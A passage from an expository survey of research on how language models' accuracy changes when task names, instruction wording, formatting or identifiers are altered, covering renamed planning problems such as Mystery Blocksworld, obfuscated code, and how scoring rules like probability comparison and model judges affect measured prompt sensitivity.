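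Performance on MMLU fell little. Sun and colleagues plausibly attribute this to its questions all having the same form, which made the students' instructions resemble the seen ones. To check this, the researchers measured the distance between the model's internal representations for seen and unseen instructions, and found it was smallest for MMLU. Across individual instructions, larger distances tended to go with larger losses, but the relationship was weak (p = 0.08).

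They then gave Flan-T5 11B several kinds of instruction on seven BIG-bench datasets:

| Instruction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seen in tuning, for the most similar task | 60.5 |
| Seen in tuning, for a different task | 57.4 |
| Unseen, written by the students | 56.8 |
| Unseen, written by the task's designer | 56.4 |
| Nonsensical | 39.3 |
| Seen, but negated | 30.0 |

In tests by Sun and colleagues, wrong but familiar instructions did about as well as correct but unfamiliar ones. The paper emphasises that the wrong instructions did better, but they were ahead by only 0.6 points and on just four of the seven datasets. Even a tie is odd, although the wrong instructions did request the right output format, and the input often makes the rest of the task fairly clear.

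The negated instructions told the model not to do the task, so a model that follows instructions should score low. Negation reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 11.2% on one dataset, but accuracy rose slightly on another, which tests reasoning about what people know and believe. Flan-T5 therefore responded to the meaning of some instructions, even though it could often do the task with the wrong one.

The proposed remedy trains the model to respond alike to different wordings. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase instructions from the tuning data. They then put a few trainable vectors, called a *soft prompt*, in front of the input, and trained only these while the model itself stayed fixed. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, the training penalised differences between the model's output probabilities under the original instruction and under its paraphrase. The measure of difference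 was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*w*) log(*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*))

Here *p* and *q* are the two sets of probabilities, and the sum runs over every word *w* in the model's vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two sets are identical.

The soft prompt with the extra penalty raised Flan-T5 3B's scores on unseen wordings by 0.4 points on MMLU and 1.8 on BIG-bench, and Alpaca 7B's by 2.1 and 3.7. Without the penalty, the soft prompt added at most 0.3 points. Retraining the whole model on the paraphrases lowered Flan-T5's scores by 7 to 10 points. The gains from the penalized soft prompt were modest, and Alpaca 7B still scored lower with unseen wordings than with seen ones.

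### Common words and predictable sentences

If models do better with wordings they have seen, they might also do better with ordinary language in general. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) tested this in *The language of prompting* with 550 prompts that systematically varied grammar and vocabulary. One prompt for film reviews was "Do you find this movie review positive?" Others turned the question into a statement or an order, changed the tense, replaced "do" with "might" or "must", or replaced "review" with "appraisal". The researchers tested two base models (LLaMA 30B and Meta's OPT in two sizes) and OPT-IML, the instruction-tuned version of OPT, on six datasets.

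Their measure of ordinary language was *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of *n* words it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | earlier words))

Earlier research had found that prompts with lower perplexity work better, which implies a negative correlation between perplexity and accuracy. Leidinger and colleagues calculated the rank correlation for each of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. It was negative in 15 and positive in 15, and ranged from −0.59 to 0.49. Word frequency, the number of meanings a word has and prompt length were no better as general explanations of accuracy.

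The results for individual words are just as irregular. OPT-IML 30B had trained on many instructions containing the word "review", but on IMDB it scored 88.8% with "review" and 93.1% with "commentary". On the inference datasets, "implication" beat "entailment" in 7 of 10 comparisons, and LLaMA 30B gained 12 points on one dataset when "implication" replaced "entailment". A familiar task name gave little advantage here, although one word inside a sentence is a smaller cue than a field name on every item.

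Changing "must" to "might" lowered OPT 30B's score on SST-2 by 17 points, though "Might you find this movie review positive?" is oddly phrased and slightly changes the question. Instruction tuning helped on SST-2, where OPT-IML 30B averaged between 91% and 93% with every kind of wording. On IMDB its averages still ranged from 71% to 96%, although it had been tuned on both datasets. The best prompt for one dataset could be nearly useless on another. The smaller OPT-IML reached 97.6% on IMDB with the statement "This movie review makes people want to watch this movie," but the same prompt scored barely above chance on SST-2, which also consists of film reviews.

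Leidinger and colleagues included a prompt with no instruction, only the text and a line offering "yes" or "no". With this prompt, the smaller OPT-IML scored 93.0% on IMDB and 12.8% on SST-2. Guessing would give about 50%, so on SST-2 the model must have told good reviews from bad ones but swapped "yes" and "no". The prompt didn't define these labels, so the error can hardly be blamed on the model. Each BoolQ item contains its own question, so removing the instruction took away little information. OPT-IML 30B scored 72.0% on BoolQ without an instruction, higher than its average for any kind of instruction.

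### Did earlier tests ever state the task?

That result raises a doubt about many reports that models are oversensitive to wording. Perhaps the prompts simply never said what the task was. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, examined this by comparing two kinds of prompt. The "minimal" ones follow the style of the original GPT-3 paper, which many later studies copied. A minimal prompt for SST-2 looks like this:

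```
A warm and funny film with a wonderful cast.
All in all, the film was
```

The tester then checks whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next word. An "instruction" prompt states the task and lists the permitted answers, roughly like this:

```
Is the sentence below negative or positive?
Reply with one of those two words.
Sentence: A warm and funny film with a wonderful cast.
Sentiment:
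```

They wrote or collected ten prompts of each kind for three classification and four multiple-choice datasets. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B.

Instruction prompts made the biggest difference on the multiple-choice datasets, where accuracy varied by 20 to 30 points across the minimal prompts but only 2 to 3 across the instruction prompts. Average accuracy rose by only 3 points, so clear instructions mainly raised accuracy on the worst prompts. Results on classification were less consistent. Minimal prompts did better on AG News with every model, and sometimes on the other two datasets with Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.2 3B. These exceptions mostly involved base models, which may not make good use of long instructions.

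Two demonstrations per class improved accuracy and reduced the variation more reliably than anything else, especially in tuned models. *Calibration* worked almost as well. The tester runs the prompt with an empty text, records the model's bias toward each answer word, and corrects for it. Combining the two methods added little, which suggests that they solve much the same problem.

**Probabilities of the answer words.** Pecher and colleagues also examined how probable the answer words were. With minimal prompts, the probabilities ranged from about 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻³¹. The test still counts the more probable word as the model's answer, even if both words are among the least likely continuations. After "All in all, the film was", for example, a model would be much more likely to write "great" than "positive". It may have judged the review correctly and still give an almost random answer when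 the test compares only two words it is very unlikely to write.

Instruction prompts usually gave the answer words much higher probabilities. The correlation between a prompt's accuracy and the average probability of its answer words was 0.757 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.532 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.337 for Llama 2 13B. Squared, these correlations mean that 57%, 28% and 11% of the variation in accuracy is associated with the probabilities. A very low probability is thus a useful warning of poor accuracy, but probability does not reliably rank prompts for every model. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, did well on SST-2 even with low probabilities.

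**Probes of the internal layers.** Pecher and colleagues tested whether a vague prompt hurts only the model's final choice of word or also disrupts its earlier processing. They used *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict the correct label from a model's internal activity. They ran the training items through the model, recorded each layer's output, trained a separate probe on each layer, and measured its accuracy on test items. They call this linear probing, but they used support vector machines that can draw curved boundaries between classes, because linear classifiers scored below chance in the later layers.

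On SST-2 and AG News, the probes were almost equally accurate with both kinds of prompt from the middle layers on. The model had the information, and the minimal prompt mainly made it less likely to output it. On the multiple-choice datasets, the probes were about 10 points less accurate with minimal prompts, which counts against the paper's opening claim that models can do the task internally whatever the prompt. A model may be less likely to compute an answer when the prompt doesn't ask for one.

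But the two sets of prompts differ in more than the instruction. All ten instruction prompts for multiple choice end with "Answer:". Of the ten minimal prompts, two end that way, five end with phrases such as "I think it is", and three have no cue. Some of the 20-to-30-point spread could therefore come from these different endings. The instruction prompts are also more alike, which would reduce their spread even if the task description had no effect.

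Underspecified prompts probably explain a good part of the sensitivity in studies that copied the GPT-3 prompts, but they can't explain the rest of this section's results. Webson and Pavlick's proper instructions stated the task, and T0 11B's scores still ranged from 69% to 81%. Leidinger and colleagues listed the permitted answers in every prompt, and Sun and colleagues got their instructions from people who knew the tasks. Pecher and colleagues themselves conclude that instruction prompts alone don't remove the problem.

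### Which explanations these tests can separate

Of the five possible causes of a name effect, missed answers are the easiest to isolate. Most of these studies ruled them out by comparing the probabilities of the options. Pecher and colleagues also scored the text that the models wrote, and by that measure the minimal prompts often did no better than chance. Any gap between the two scores for the same prompt shows how much the result depends on getting the model to write a permitted answer.

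Omitting the instruction can show whether a model fails for lack of information, but only if the tester knows how well people do without it. The human study measured this for inference tasks. People could usually guess the task from an irrelevant prompt, so lost information is a poor explanation for T0++ scoring at chance on three of the irrelevant templates. No such human baseline exists for sentiment with bare "yes" and "no", where the prompt leaves the answer open. Demonstrations can't show whether missing information caused a failure, because they supply the task description, the layout and the expected answer words all at once.

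Of the tests in this section, misleading instructions that call for the opposite answer to the familiar task's are the best way to check whether a model is recognising that task instead of following the request. Webson and Pavlick's templates contain neither "Premise" nor "entailment", and T0++ recognised inference from the two sentences alone. Its behaviour is therefore no evidence that it relies on task names, but it gives reason to expect that some models would do inference even if a tester replaced every name.

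Average accuracy reveals little about the initial probabilities of the answer words. A model that always answers "yes" gets about half the items right under any instruction, so it could appear to ignore every instruction equally. Counting how often the model gives each answer would reveal this bias, and calibration can then show how much of the accuracy loss the bias causes.

Testing the layout explanation requires varying whether an instruction's wording appeared in a model's tuning data, and only Sun and colleagues did this. However, their seen instructions were general, while most of the students' were written for a particular task, so familiarity was not the only difference. Flan-T5, T0++ and Alpaca were each tuned on a different set of instructions. Testing each model on the wordings used to tune the others would have separated familiarity from generality, because the same instruction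 would have been seen for one model and unseen for another.

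## Tests that rename everything in a planning problem or program

Unlike in the language tasks discussed so far, a tester can replace every meaningful word in a planning problem and still give the model the complete rules.

### A three-block problem in PDDL

Planning means finding a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Researchers usually write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file defines the actions and the kinds of facts that can hold (*predicates*), and a task file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal.

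The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. It can pick a block up from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, or unstack it. The rule for picking up looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (hand-empty) (on-table ?x) (clear ?x))
  :effect (and (not (hand-empty)) (not (on-table ?x))
               (not (clear ?x)) (holding ?x)))
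```

The hand must be empty, and the block must be on the table and clear, which means that nothing is on top of it. After the action, the hand is holding the block and those three facts no longer hold. Suppose that block C is on block A, and block B stands beside them. The goal is a tower with C at the bottom, A in the middle and B on top:

```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (hand-empty) (on-table a) (on-table b)
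       (on c a) (clear c) (clear b))
(:goal (and (on b a) (on a c)))
```

In the best-known renamed version, Mystery Blocksworld, picking up becomes "attack", a clear block has "province", and an empty hand is "harmony":

```
(:action attack
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (harmony) (planet ?x) (province ?x))
  :effect (and (not (harmony)) (not (planet ?x))
               (not (province ?x)) (pain ?x)))
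```

The shortest plan has six steps in both versions.

| Step | Ordinary names | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | feast C from A |
| 2 | put down C | succumb C |
| 3 | pick up A | attack A |
| 4 | stack A on C | overcome A from C |
| 5 | pick up B | attack B |
| 6 | stack B on A | overcome B from A |

It is easy to prove that this always works. A situation *s* is a set of facts. An action is possible if its preconditions *P* are all in *s*, and it changes *s* by deleting some facts *D* and adding others *A*:

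new situation = (*s* \ *D*) ∪ *A*

Let ρ be a renaming that gives every name a different new one. Then ρ(*P*) is contained in ρ(*s*) exactly when *P* is contained in *s*, and renaming the new situation gives the same set as applying the renamed action to the renamed situation. Repeating this for each step shows that a plan reaches the goal if and only if the renamed plan reaches the renamed goal. (The proof fails if two names become one. If "clear" and "on-table" both turned into "province", the rules themselves would change.)

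The renamed rules are complete, so a person could solve the problem with pencil and paper without realising that it involved blocks. Lost information therefore can't explain a drop in a model's score. The choice of new names still matters, because some have no meaning and others have a misleading one. Random strings such as "xavirm" are meaningless, like the neutral labels in the earlier tests. Words such as "attack" and "feast" have ordinary meanings that are wrong here, so they are closer to the reversed labels.

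### Eight competition domains with random names

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used random strings as the new names. They first posted the study in November 2025 and have since added newer models. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks for each. Besides Blocksworld, the domains include an elevator that delivers passengers (Miconic), robots that paint floor tiles (Floortile) and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, a common benchmark for language models.

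In the obfuscated version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a program called VAL checked the plans. The prompt included two solved examples, so the test was not strictly zero-shot, but the examples came from other domains, and models could not learn from them what the renamed actions did.

| Model | Standard tasks solved (of 360) | Obfuscated tasks solved | Share of standard score kept |
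|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |

The best conventional planning program in the comparison, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 tasks. Renaming doesn't affect it because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

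With random strings in place of ordinary names, GPT-4.1 went from 20 solved tasks to none, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 245 to 231. The name effects are similar, at 5.6 and 3.9 percentage points, so you can't infer much from a small name effect when a model scored close to zero with ordinary names. Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss may also be chance, since it solved four more Transport tasks with random strings than with ordinary names, and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks.

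Corrêa and colleagues also read the reasoning that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote before answering. In the obfuscated versions of Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, it consistently worked out which domain it was dealing with from the structure of the rules. It never did so in the other four. (The prompt normally names the domain in its first sentence, and Corrêa and colleagues don't list that name among their replacements. Had it stayed in, though, the model would probably have mentioned it in all eight.)

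With obfuscation, the model's total fell by seven tasks both in the domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it did not (from 141 to 134). If its high obfuscated score came from recognising familiar domains, the losses should have been concentrated in those four.

### The same 40 problems with more and more names replaced

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, separated two reasons why a problem might be hard for a model, its structure and its vocabulary. They measured structural difficulty by the length of the shortest valid plan, which a program found by searching through the possible situations step by step. Renaming everything in a problem can't change this length.

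Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, was tested on 40 Blocksworld problems in five versions. Each successive version replaced a larger share of the predicate and action names with meaningless strings. The prompt contained the full rules and no demonstrations.

| Names replaced | Valid plans | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 52.0–79.9 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 32.9–62.5 |
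| 75% | 37.5% | 24.2–53.0 |
| 100% | 40.0% | 26.3–55.4 |

The model attempted a plan for every problem, so refusals don't explain any of the decline. It solved 11 fewer of the 40 problems in the last row than in the first. The sample is small, but if the two scores were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Differences between neighbouring rows are too small to interpret.

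Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model can interpret the names. They are right that the names caused the drop, since nothing else in the problems changed, but the names could have lowered the scores in more than one way. The failed plans contained both malformed actions and actions whose preconditions did not hold. A malformed action might be only a slip in copying an unfamiliar string. The scoring rule also rejected any plan with an action name from outside the renamed domain, so a model that understood the problem but wrote "pick-up" would have failed. Counting the two kinds of error separately would show how much of the drop came from faulty planning.

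Using the same problems in every version was important. In another test, Debnath and colleagues generated separate sets of ordinary and renamed problems and ran 40 from each. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% of the ordinary problems and 35% of the renamed ones, while the smaller Qwen 2.5-14B fell from 40% to zero. Because the two sets contained different problems, neither comparison isolates the effect of renaming.

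They also found that an old planning technique predicts structural difficulty well without solving the problem. It estimates how soon each goal could become true if actions never undid anything. The estimate's rank correlation with the shortest plan length was 0.89 on ordinary Blocksworld and 0.92 on the renamed version. It can identify problems that need long plans, but it can't predict that a model will do worse on the same problem in a different vocabulary.

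### Are misleading words worse than meaningless ones?

Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, tested 20 sets of replacement names on Blocksworld puzzles with four blocks. They used QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team that writes long reasoning before it answers. Their prompts described the rules in sentences instead of PDDL and included one solved example. The table shows accuracy for some of the 20 sets. Each set also renamed the predicates.

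| Names for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The ordinary names | 96% |
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
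| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |

Random strings look much less harmful than English words, but with them QwQ explicitly recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the strings back. Its reasoning then took about 2,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), compared with the 15,000 to 20,000 typical of successful solutions under other names. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that a version of the renamed puzzle was in QwQ's training data. They did not see QwQ recognise Blocksworld under the other names, even though their example prompt still calls the objects "Block A" and "Block B".

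The invented words in the fifth row are probably a better neutral condition. Their result of 29% is close to the 25% average for the 14 sets of English words in the main experiments. So most of the loss seems to come from removing the ordinary names, and a typical set of misleading words seems to add little.

Some English words do much more harm than others. Kharlapenko and colleagues think that words from one coherent subject, such as gardening, make their usual meanings harder for the model to set aside. The cooking words don't fit this explanation well, because they are just as coherent and scored 27%. "Connect" and "disconnect" are also fairly good names for stacking and unstacking, yet that set is at the bottom of the table. The 7% for "release" and "grasp" is easier to explain, because "release" means pick up and "grasp" means put down in that set, much like the swapped labels that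 GPT-4 and ChatGPT often failed to adopt.

### What happens inside the model

Kharlapenko and colleagues mainly wanted to know how a model comes to use a word like "attack" for picking up a block. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer a vector, a long list of numbers, represents each token in its context. The researchers collected the vectors for every mention of an action in QwQ's reasoning, averaged them within a short stretch of text, and repeated this every 200 tokens. They then subtracted the average over all the actions:

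centred vector for "attack" = vector for "attack" − average vector of the four actions

This removes what the actions have in common. They compared centred vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

As the reasoning went on, the vector for "attack" became more similar to the vectors for the words that meant "pick up" in other renamed versions. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, roughly when QwQ stopped examining single actions and began combining them into sequences. By then, the vectors grouped by what each action did rather than by the word that named it.

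This change does not require special training in reasoning. The model QwQ was developed from showed nearly the same change when the researchers gave it QwQ's reasoning to read. Language models in general seem to adjust how they represent a word when a long text uses it in a new way, and QwQ seems to benefit because it writes such a text for itself.

A change in the vectors might only accompany better problem solving without contributing to it. To test this, the researchers took vectors from late in successful solutions and mixed them into the model's processing early in new ones, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500:

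new vector = ⅔ × current vector + ⅓ × late vector

They rescaled the result to its original length. They used either vectors from the same set of names or an average over all the sets. Averaging should keep the information about what the action does and remove the information about the particular word.

For the "attack" names, accuracy rose from 33% to about 43% at the best of four layers. Averaged over 14 sets of names, the statistically significant gains were between 1.4 and 1.8 points, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. Random vectors gave no gain at layer 20 but helped in early layers, perhaps by weakening the words' usual meanings.

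Two further experiments support this result. Replacing the action vectors with averages for the matching actions gave higher accuracy than using averages for the wrong ones. Subtracting the late vectors lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones. However, QwQ did reasonably well when a single vector replaced all the actions, and in later layers, mixing in vectors for the wrong actions helped about as much as mixing in the right ones. So some of the benefit must come from something other than the meaning of each action.

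The interventions therefore show that these representations matter somewhat, but a gain of one or two points is small compared with the drop of about 60 points from renaming. The method may understate their importance, since it altered only 1,000 tokens of reasoning that typically ran to more than 15,000. It's also possible that QwQ usually fails for other reasons, such as losing track of a long search.

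### Reasoning length and token limits

Renaming makes models write much more. Kharlapenko and colleagues compared several models on 300 four-block puzzles, using both the ordinary names and the "attack" names.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, "attack" names | Average tokens, ordinary | Average tokens, "attack" names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 92% | 18% | 556 | 3,837 |
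| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81% | 8% | 2,387 | 8,500 |
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | 48% | 19% | 1,162 | 9,200 |
| QwQ-32B | 96% | 35% | 3,633 | 16,186 |

(Nemotron's scores are too low because it often found the right answer but wrote it in a format that the scoring program couldn't read.)

A limit on output length can turn this extra work into errors. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, QwQ would probably keep most of its score under the ordinary names but lose most of its solutions under the "attack" names, which typically needed 15,000 tokens or more. The name effect would then be close to the full 96 points. The study's limit was 24,576 tokens and the average output was above 16,000, so some attempts very likely reached the limit. This may account for part of the 61-point name effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more on Corrêa and colleagues' obfuscated tasks, and sometimes reached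 its maximum of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

More computation does not always shrink the name effect. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, check each of its plans action by action and try again if it found a mistake, for up to ten rounds. On problems with three to five blocks, the results were:

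| | Ordinary names | Renamed | Name effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 49.8% | 22.3% | 27.5 |
| With self-checking | 85.5% | 35.2% | 50.3 |
| With self-checking and majority votes | 89.3% | 37.8% | 51.5 |
| With a perfect checker | 91.5% | 37.3% | 54.2 |

The prompts contained 16 solved examples, so the model probably did not fail for lack of explanation. Self-checking raised both scores, but it helped far more with the ordinary names, so the effect of the names nearly doubled. Even when a program that always judged plans correctly checked its work, the model could not repair most of the renamed plans. The difficulty must have been in producing a valid plan, not in noticing a wrong one.

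### Renamed identifiers in programs

Computer programs allow a similar test, because renaming a program's variables and functions doesn't change how it runs. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), Le, Pham and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick to work through programs step by step and predict their output. They used 37 programs from ClassEval, a set of realistic classes with descriptive names, and 96 from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition solutions whose names are often single letters. The table gives the four models' average accuracy over five runs.

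| Names in the program | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Placeholders such as "var1" | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Strings of look-alike characters | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Terms from an unrelated field, such as medicine | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Misleading, such as "compute_max" for a sum | 81.1% | 87.2% |

Every replacement lowered the averages. Names that are hard to tell apart lowered them the most, even more than misleading names, so some of the loss probably comes from mixing up variables. Placeholders are less easily mixed up, but they still lowered the averages by 4 to 7 points.

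One reason for the losses may be that the original names help a model recall a program from training. Le and colleagues tested this by giving the programs new inputs that led to different outputs. On LiveCodeBench programs, GPT-4o gave the old output 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike names and 2 times with misleading ones. Llama 4 Maverick did so 9, 5 and 3 times. The other two models showed almost no such effect, so recall can't explain all of the losses.

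Output prediction is a good test because the names don't affect the correct answer, whereas a summary can reasonably depend on them. On ClassEval, the rating of GPT-4o's class summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 without the original names. In one example, GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game with the original names but described only grid updates without them. A person would have lost a useful clue there too. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, also found smaller naming effects when a model could work out the answer from nearby code.

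Some of these tests have a human baseline. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026), students predicted the output of short functions. Their accuracy was about 40%, and it fell by 1.8 points with uninformative variable names and by 2.4 points with misleading ones. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave the same 20 functions to small open models. Uninformative names barely changed the accuracy of the two strongest, both trained to reason at length (one went from 63.8% to 64.2%, the other from 45.0% to 44.0%). Misleading names lowered their accuracy by 12 and 11 points, a larger drop than the students', though 20 functions are too few for the exact figures to be reliable.

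### Does slower success count as understanding?

A model that solves a renamed problem has still solved it, even if it writes four times as much as usual. If needing extra work on the same problem showed a lack of understanding, people would fail the test too, since they read a familiar argument more slowly in unfamiliar notation. A sensible person would probably begin Mystery Blocksworld by writing a glossary, and few would count that as a failure to understand.

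The extra reasoning might help the model recognize a familiar problem, as QwQ did with the random strings, and then use a method it already knows. Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld by the well-known method of putting every block on the table and rebuilding. Still, Corrêa and colleagues' tasks were new, and some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, so the models can't have remembered the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved 134 of 180 tasks from the rules alone in the four domains it never identified. That is good evidence that it can work out what the rules imply, which is the kind of understanding that matters for these tests.

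Long reasoning that ends in failure is harder to interpret. QwQ got about two thirds of the "attack" puzzles wrong after an average of about 16,000 tokens, and the extra text may be fruitless searching. GPT-4.1's score of zero on the obfuscated competition tasks is also ambiguous. It could not solve problems of that size with random names, but it solved 18% of the four-block puzzles with misleading names, so it had some ability to work from renamed rules that did not show up on the harder test.

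## Paraphrase studies and the share of variation due to scoring

A program can check whether a plan works, whatever names the plan uses, but most language tasks have no such checker and are scored by rules that look for an answer in a particular form. When two wordings of a prompt produce different scores, the model may have given different answers, or the same answers in a form that the rule handles differently. To find out how much of the difference comes from the rule, researchers write many prompts that ask for the same thing, and some also score the same model in more than one way.

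### Colons, capitals and numbering

Some of the largest differences come from changes that leave almost every word in place. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the instruction and solved examples fixed for each of 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, and varied the punctuation after field names, spacing, capitalization and item numbering. They drew ten formats at random for each task and measured the *spread*, the accuracy of the best format minus the accuracy of the worst.

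The median spread was 7.5 points. The best-known figure, 76 points for Llama 2 13B, is the extreme case. The prompts contained one or five solved examples, so these are not zero-shot results.

Some single formatting changes had large effects. On a task with four types of stereotype as answers, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing would score about 25% if the types were equally common, so with the colons the model probably kept choosing an answer that was rarely correct. On a task with two input sentences, accuracy was 36.0% when the format numbered them I and II and 61.4% when it lettered them A and B. Neither version hints at the task, so two testers who choose different neutral layouts may get very different name effects.

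The spread grows with the number of formats tested, so the extreme figures are hard to compare. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. With 320 formats, the largest spread for Llama 2 70B was 87.6 points. A name effect is more comparable to the difference between two formats chosen at random. If the scores for ten formats follow a normal distribution, a spread of 7.5 points means that two random formats typically differ by about 2.7 points. Several of the single-task name effects that Bigoulaeva and colleagues found for the Llama 2 13B base model are no larger than that.

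Formatting also changed which model looked better. When Llama 2 13B and 70B differed by at least 2 points under one format, the lower-scoring model led by at least 2 points under another format 14% of the time.

Most of these figures come from comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers. Sclar and colleagues also scored outputs by whether they began with the right answer. Under that rule, a single formatting change moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases, compared with 11% under the probability comparison. The scoring rule therefore affected how sensitive the models appeared, but they were sensitive to formatting under both rules.

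### Three scores for one model on MMLU

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B had a much lower score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, than Meta had published. Hugging Face traced the difference to the evaluation software. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that all run MMLU with five solved examples.

| Program | How it decides the model's answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B | GPT-NeoX-20B |
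|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU code | most probable of the letters A to D | 63.6% | 55.8% | 26.2% |
| HELM (Stanford) | the text the model writes, which must be the right letter | 63.7% | 57.1% | 25.6% |
| Harness (EleutherAI), early 2023 | most probable of the four full answers, letter and text | 48.8% | 52.7% | 33.3% |

Falcon-40B beats LLaMA-65B under the Harness but loses to it under the other two programs. The Harness also used a slightly different prompt, which left out the line naming the exam subject and added the word "Choices", so the table can't show exactly how much of the 15-point gap for LLaMA-65B comes from scoring. The original code and HELM gave nearly equal results despite small differences between their own prompts, which suggests that comparing full answers caused most of the gap.

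GPT-NeoX-20B, by contrast, scored near chance (25%) when it had to choose a letter and did better with full answers. A weak model may assign a somewhat higher probability to the right answer text without being able to connect it to its letter.

### How synonyms divide the credit

A model can split its probability among several ways of giving the same answer, as Wei and colleagues noted about probability scoring. This is a weakness of comparing full answers that comparing letters mostly avoids.

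Suppose the question is where a cook should keep milk, and the options are "refrigerator" and "cellar". The model might give these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Next text | After the question | After a generic prompt such as "Answer:" | First number divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| fridge (not an option) | 0.60 | 0.002 | 300 |
| refrigerator | 0.06 | 0.0002 | 300 |
| cellar | 0.08 | 0.0008 | 100 |

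The model puts 66% of its probability on the right place, but a plain comparison of the two options picks "cellar". The correction in the last column divides out how probable the answer is when nobody has asked anything in particular:

corrected score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | generic prompt)

Now "refrigerator" has the highest score. The correction works in this example because the model gives "fridge" ten times the probability of "refrigerator" in both columns, so the factor cancels. It doesn't add back the probability that went to "fridge".

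If the preference for one synonym depends on the question, the factor no longer cancels. The division can also favour odd answers. An option whose probability rises from one in a million after the generic prompt to one in a thousand after the question scores 1,000 and beats both of the options above. The tester must also choose the generic prompt, and its wording can affect the result. Pecher and colleagues used the same idea when they calibrated with an empty text in place of the item.

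### Twelve templates and a model as judge

Another way around the problem is to let the model write its answer and ask a second model whether the answer is right. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Flaw or Artifact?* to test whether reported prompt sensitivity came mostly from the scoring.

The study covered seven instruction-tuned models, four open (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The other three ask for free answers: NarrativeQA (stories), MATH (mathematics) and SimpleQA (facts). GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which gave 12 templates per benchmark. Every model always wrote its most probable next word, so random sampling could not cause differences.

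On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they scored the four open models in two ways. The usual rule compared the probabilities of the options. In the other method, Gemini 2.0 Flash was given the question, the reference answer and the model's written answer, and judged whether the two answers matched. They scored the three commercial models only with the Gemini judge.

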